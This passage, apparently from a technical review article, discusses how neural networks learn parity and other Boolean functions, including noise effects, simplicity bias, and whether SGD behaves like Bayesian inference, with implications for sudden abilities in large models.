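| Majority of 4, ties count as 1 | 32% | OR of the 4 bits | 2.2 | 75% |
| 1 if exactly 3 or 4 of 8 bits are 1 | 20% | 1 if 2, 3 or 4 bits are 1 | 0.4 | 89% |

A benchmark made only of parities and odd majorities is therefore misleading. On these functions, a network that predicts noisy data as well as possible has also found the true rule, so the benchmark can't test whether the network would find the rule when doing so conflicts with predicting the data. Changing the majority from 5 bits to 4, out of 30, was enough to almost eliminate the transformers' advantage over LSTMs.

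### Random functions of a few bits

If the chance that no relevant bit has flipped is above one half, the label of the altered string is always the best guess for the label of the original. This holds for all functions of 5 bits up to a flip rate of 12.9 percent, and for all functions of 7 bits up to 9.4 percent. Weinberger and Shayevitz proved that at any fixed flip rate up to about 9.7 percent, the share of functions with this property approaches zero as the strings get longer.

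*Trapped by simplicity* tested transformers on 3,200 random functions of 5 to 7 bits out of 10, with flip rates of up to 30 percent. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on altered strings but often gave wrong answers on unaltered ones. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain these errors, since there were 5,000 training examples and only 1,024 possible strings.

The paper's explanation is that noise favours a simpler rule and transformers already prefer simple rules. The paper proves that, for random functions of n bits with n large, the best predictor on noisy strings is on average less sensitive than the target. At a flip rate of 30 percent, its average sensitivity is about 0.24n, compared with 0.5n for the target. Transformers did worse on clean strings when this difference was larger. However, the best predictor also tended to have a larger advantage over the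 target on noisy strings in those cases, and that alone would draw any learner away from the target.

To separate the two causes, the researchers used the last function in the table, on strings of 14 bits. On altered strings, its best predictor is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the target, but the predictor's sensitivity is 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the target. Transformers moved toward this simpler predictor, while LSTMs memorized the training set. When the researchers changed the training objective to reward high sensitivity, transformers could learn the target, but only if the reward was about the right strength. The same change didn't help with the majority of 4 bits out of 30, where the wrong rule has a larger advantage on altered strings.

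Wrong labels don't create this conflict as long as fewer than half are wrong, because the correct label is still more likely for every string and the target remains the best predictor. In the 2022 comparison with LSTMs, transformers learned all ten random functions that each depended on 5 of the 50 bits when 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The noise in *Sometimes less is more* has the same effect as wrong labels, because it flips one relevant bit, which always reverses the parity. The transformers' success there shows that they tolerate wrong labels, but doesn't imply that they would recover other rules from strings with flipped bits.

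## What the results have been taken to show about generalization

Researchers have used results on bit strings to argue that gradient training suits only simple computations, that networks generalize because they prefer simple functions, that SGD does not behave like Bayesian inference, and that a sudden gain in ability can follow a long period of hidden progress. Each argument extends a result on short bit strings to networks in general, and the evidence for that extension is usually weaker than the evidence for the original result.

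### Low-order computations

Tesauro and Janssens concluded in 1988 that backpropagation "should be used only for learning of low-order computations", and thought the same was probably true of every known supervised method for neural networks. They based this on their parity runs and on analyses of related algorithms, which suggested that training time grows exponentially with order. If so, networks could not learn any high-order function on long strings.

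Tesauro and Janssens acknowledged that it is hard to extrapolate from results on inputs of 2 to 8 bits. They had also required the network to get every string right. They suggested measuring the time needed to reach a lower accuracy, though they expected this time to grow exponentially too.

Parity alone also can't show that order causes slow training. Tesauro and Janssens explained order informally as the smallest number of bits that give at least partial information about the output. This matches Minsky and Papert's definition for parity, but the two differ for a function that returns 0 when the first bit is 0 and otherwise returns the parity of the remaining n − 1 bits. The first bit alone gives partial information, so the informal order is 1. Minsky and Papert's order is at least n − 1, because the function contains a parity of n − 1 bits. The leap, studied in later work, is closer to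 the informal version because it depends on which small groups of bits correlate with the output. Networks can also learn full parity, despite its order, when their weights start at +1 and −1.

As of 2026, language models trained by gradient descent can write software and prove theorems, but this doesn't show that they could learn a long parity by gradient training on labelled strings. A language model can instead write a program that checks whether the labels fit a parity and finds the relevant bits. Earlier training gave it this ability, but no gradient step uses the new problem's labels.

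In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) put labelled examples in a prompt and asked a pretrained language model for candidate programs. They ran each program on held-out examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. The model's weights didn't change, and the model received no feedback from the held-out examples. With 200 labelled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule on tasks that included variants of parity and primality testing. Transformers trained by SGD often fitted the training examples but failed to generalize reliably. So did fine-tuned language models and models that predicted labels directly from examples in the prompt.

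The standard theory of learning short programs does not explain why 200 examples were enough. For a program of L characters from an alphabet of A symbols that fits all m examples, the theory limits the error to

(L·ln A + ln(2L²/δ))/m,

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50 characters, 128 symbols and δ = 5 percent, the limit at 200 examples is 127 percent, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error of 5 percent would take about 5,100 examples. The language model probably needs fewer because it already knows about parity and tries it early. On the primality task, its recorded reasoning ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm that it could hardly have derived from a few hundred labels.

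A narrower version of the 1988 conclusion therefore still holds. Gradient training has trouble with long parities when the network starts from ordinary random weights and is trained only on the final labels. This difficulty doesn't limit what a network can compute after it has learned to reason in steps or write code.

### Simple functions, from seven bits to images

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that deep learning works because training searches for simple algorithms, built from smaller parts, that explain the data. The Boolean experiments in the section on inductive bias provide some of the clearest support for a preference for simplicity, since weakening that preference made networks generalize worse on simple targets.

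In their 2023 paper, Mingard and colleagues tried to extend this result to images. They trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and extra layers, which both push a network toward the chaotic regime, again increased the error. When they corrupted 25 or 50 percent of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the difference between strongly and weakly biased networks shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets. But the image tasks were too large for them to calculate how well functions of each complexity would fit the data, so they based the extension on "strong similarities" between the image and Boolean results.

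The Boolean experiments measured complexity by how well the output column compresses, while the image experiments estimated how densely decision boundaries are packed. The second measure is closer to sensitivity than to description length. The image results are therefore evidence that networks are biased toward functions whose output rarely changes between similar inputs, but not that they are biased toward functions with short programs. These two biases conflict on full parity, which a short program can compute but whose output changes whenever a single input bit flips.

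The share of possible inputs in the training set differs even more. When 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings are in the training set, more than 99 percent of the unseen strings are one bit flip away from a training string. A digit image has 784 pixels, so even in pure black and white there would be 2^784 possible images, and the network was trained on 1,000. A bias that works well when most unseen inputs are one flip away from a training input may not be what matters when the training set contains almost none of the possible inputs.

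Theory gives some reason to think the preference isn't limited to short strings. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) proves that adding layers to one type of random machine moves its outputs toward a distribution that favours short programs. With still more layers, the outputs collapse to "always true" and "always false". The theorem describes random machines, so it doesn't show what training will produce.

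The experiments with 5-to-7-bit inputs show that a preference for simple functions can determine how well a network generalizes when little else changes. The same explanation is plausible for small image tasks, but the experiments provide almost no evidence about text. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

### Vaintrob's argument from parity

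Bayesian inference over networks starts with a probability distribution over weights, called the prior. The simplest version discards every setting of the weights that gets any training example wrong, as in exhaustive learning, and averages the predictions of the rest. If SGD approximates this process, the prior largely explains how networks generalize, and the training path matters little.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who studies the theory of neural networks, uses parity as a counterexample. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion with Lucius Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni, Vaintrob argues that gradient training cannot find the most efficient solution to parity. The full argument has four steps:

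1. Pick a random subset of n bits. Slightly more than n labelled strings almost always determine the subset, and a small network can compute its parity.
2. A Bayesian learner therefore finds the rule from few examples, as long as its prior gives that network enough probability.
3. Gradient training relies on averages over examples. Different parities are uncorrelated, so for nearly every subset the useful part of the average is exponentially small compared with the sampling noise.
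4. SGD therefore stays near 50 percent accuracy for any practical length of time, and can't be approximating the Bayesian learner.

The third step is not true of every form of SGD. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it starts from a specially designed network. The design doesn't depend on the hidden subset, and the result covers parity. With large batches and added noise, no starting network of practical size works. In that case the error is at least

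1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/B + C)^(1/4),

where B is the batch size, σ is the size of the noise, and J is the total size of the gradients when the labels are random. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which for k-bit parities is 1 divided by the number of subsets. If J/σ is 10 and C is negligible, the bound stays below zero until a batch has more than 160,000 strings. It therefore doesn't rule out learning from single examples.

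Abbe and Sandon's network is unlike the ones people normally train, so the third step remains plausible for ordinary networks. Vaintrob presents the argument as an intuition, not a full proof, and admits that real tasks may not require solving problems like parity. Even if some do, a network might first learn easier tasks that lead it to the best solution.

### Small circuits and the XOR of 1,000 bits

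The second step depends on the prior, and is supported by a theorem in *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* (Hänni and Vaintrob, 2026). For certain scalings of the prior, and under other conditions, Bayesian learning favours functions that a small circuit can compute, so it needs little training data to learn such a function, however many spare parameters the network has.

A calculation shows why a function computed by a small circuit can be learned from little data. Suppose the prior gives the target function a probability of 2^−s. A network with an error above ε gets m random examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m. Once this probability is far below 2^−s, networks with an error of at most ε hold most of the prior probability left on networks that fit all the examples. An XOR of 1,000 bits takes roughly 2,000 gates. If specifying each gate takes 25 bits, s is 50,000, and about 330,000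 examples are enough for an error of 10 percent. Gaussian elimination needs only a little over 1,000 examples, but both numbers are tiny compared with the 2^1000 possible strings.

A commenter asked whether the theorem implies that an MLP can learn the XOR of 1,000 bits. Vaintrob replied that it can with Bayesian learning, but not with gradient descent if the XOR is over a hidden subset of the bits. Gradient descent can learn the XOR of all 1,000 bits from starting weights of +1 and −1.

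The comparison also gives the Bayesian learner unlimited computing time. In *Basics of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob notes that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. With unlimited time, a learner could find a cipher's secret key from a few examples by trying every key. SGD therefore unsurprisingly falls short of Bayesian inference on the hardest tasks, but it is harder to tell whether the two differ on ordinary ones.

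Some Bayesian networks would also do badly on parity. With the usual scaling, an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process, and for squared error its average prediction matches that of a kernel method. In the discussion with Bushnaq and Vaintrob, Hänni expects such a network to generalize poorly on Boolean functions, based only on a rough calculation. The kernel bound described earlier supports this. If this Bayesian learner has to reach a small squared error, SGD on a finite network beats it even on the XOR of two hidden bits.

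| Learner | Examples for 2 hidden bits out of n | Hidden subset of about n/2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained by SGD | about n | probably fails within polynomial time |
| Infinitely wide Bayesian network | about n² | exponentially many examples |
| Bayesian network with a circuit prior | few, depending on circuit size | few, depending on circuit size, but no efficient way to calculate the answer |

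### Where SGD matches Bayesian predictions

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) explain that SGD would sample weights with their Bayesian probabilities if the random errors in the gradient were equally large in all directions and stayed the same throughout training. Real gradient noise doesn't meet this condition exactly, so only experiments can show how closely SGD matches the Bayesian prediction.

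In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks on two-class tasks using handwritten digits, images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, film reviews from IMDb, and radar measurements of the ionosphere. For each setting, they typically trained 10,000 to 1,000,000 networks on the same training set and stopped each one when it fitted every example. They then counted how often each set of answers on the test inputs appeared, and compared these frequencies with Bayesian probabilities estimated from a Gaussian process.

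The SGD and Bayesian probabilities agreed closely for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, and for several variants of SGD. The Bayesian probabilities of the possible sets of answers varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the most probable sets. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, although the choice of optimizer and batch size made small differences. They later found a similar match on 7-bit Boolean functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* had already reported a match on a single Boolean target, along with possible signs that SGD sometimes departs from the Bayesian probabilities.

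These results are consistent with the argument from parity. A set of answers with a probability far below one in a million will usually not appear even among a million trained networks, so the comparison covers only the most likely sets. The Bayesian estimates also come from a Gaussian process, which has fixed features. The networks' close agreement with these estimates suggests that the tasks tested need little feature learning, whereas sparse parity depends on it.

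In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Bushnaq argues that networks generalize because of their architecture, and that Bayesian inference should therefore do at least as well as SGD. This is true on average if the targets are drawn from the prior, but not for every target. Two-bit XOR is a counterexample for infinitely wide networks. Testing the claim on realistic networks is difficult. Bushnaq criticizes a 2021 attempt by Izmailov and colleagues to sample a network's Bayesian distribution with several long random walks through its weights. The walks' predictions mostly agreed, but some individual weights differed greatly between walks. Bushnaq thinks the walks probably didn't visit the different regions of weight space in the right proportions.

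*Almost Bayesian*, a 2026 conference paper by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, offers a way to reconcile the two views. They model the late stage of training and find that if SGD settles, it does so into a Bayesian distribution modified to account for how accessible different weights are. This could explain why Bayesian predictions work for digit images but fail for parity, where good weights exist but SGD doesn't reach them. However, the result is local, so it can't predict which region a network will reach from its starting weights.

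### Does learning need incremental steps?

Vaintrob proposes that training favors efficient solutions only among small changes to what the network has already learned. Some "learning story" must therefore connect the random start to the final solution. Staircase functions fit this description because each term the network learns exposes the next bit. Vaintrob also expects networks to often learn solutions with more separate parts than the most efficient one.

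Hänni goes further and doubts that SGD could invent most mathematical concepts, because people find them largely by thinking about what concept they need. Bushnaq replies that such thinking may consist of many small local searches, in which earlier results determine what to try next. On that view, SGD could produce a system that uses reasoning to make discoveries that SGD could not make directly. The program-writing experiments are a modest example, since a model trained by gradient descent found rules that direct gradient training missed.

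The parity results suggest two changes to Vaintrob's explanation. First, the steps don't have to improve accuracy, because in sparse parity the relevant weights grow while accuracy stays near 50 percent. Second, a network doesn't always need to learn simpler functions first, because it can solve full parity in one step when its weights start at +1 or −1. Gradient training needs a detectable signal in the gradient at each stage, and a series of simpler solutions is only one way to provide it.

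### Sudden abilities in large models

Some language models can do certain tasks only above a certain size. Barak and colleagues mention such jumps as a reason to study sparse parity, where the error also drops suddenly. If large models behave similarly, a model that scores no better than chance may still be close to acquiring an ability, and measurements of its weights might reveal this before its score improves. Barak and colleagues also cite work by Nanda and Lieberum, who found hidden progress in transformers trained on arithmetic. This work extends the idea beyond parity, but only to other tasks with exact rules.

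The parity curves follow one network during training, whereas claims about sudden abilities often compare separate models of different sizes. A small model that never acquires an ability may not be making any hidden progress toward it. The two kinds of jump could still be related. If larger models learn faster and all models train for the same number of steps, an ability will seem to appear at the smallest size for which the plateau ends before training does.

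The scoring method can also create a jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 90 to 99 percent, its score rises from 0.1 to 35 to 90 percent. Scoring each step separately would show the steady improvement, with no need to examine the weights. More detailed scoring doesn't help in the same way with sparse parity, where a nearly right guess earns no credit.

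Barak and colleagues leave open whether tasks in language or programming contain parity-like searches. Some real data have this structure. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is a check digit calculated from all the others. If the other digits are random, someone missing just one of them can't predict the check digit better than chance. But such cases don't show that this structure causes sudden gains in large models.

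To show that an ability depends on its features the way a parity does, researchers would first have to identify those features, then show that the full set predicts the right answer while every smaller set does no better than chance. Ordinary text probably fails this test in most cases because its features are correlated. Such correlations can also make a parity much easier to learn.

Changing the training data would be a more practical test. If a plateau comes from a parity-like search, adding irrelevant features should make it much longer, especially when the ability depends on more features at once. Adding labels for intermediate results should shorten it. Researchers could also choose a measure of hidden progress using some training runs and check whether it predicts when the jump happens in others. The measure should behave differently in control runs with random labels. The largest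 weight change passed this control on parity, but Barak and colleagues chose that measure because their theory predicted that the relevant weights would grow. For most abilities of a language model, nobody yet knows which weights to measure.
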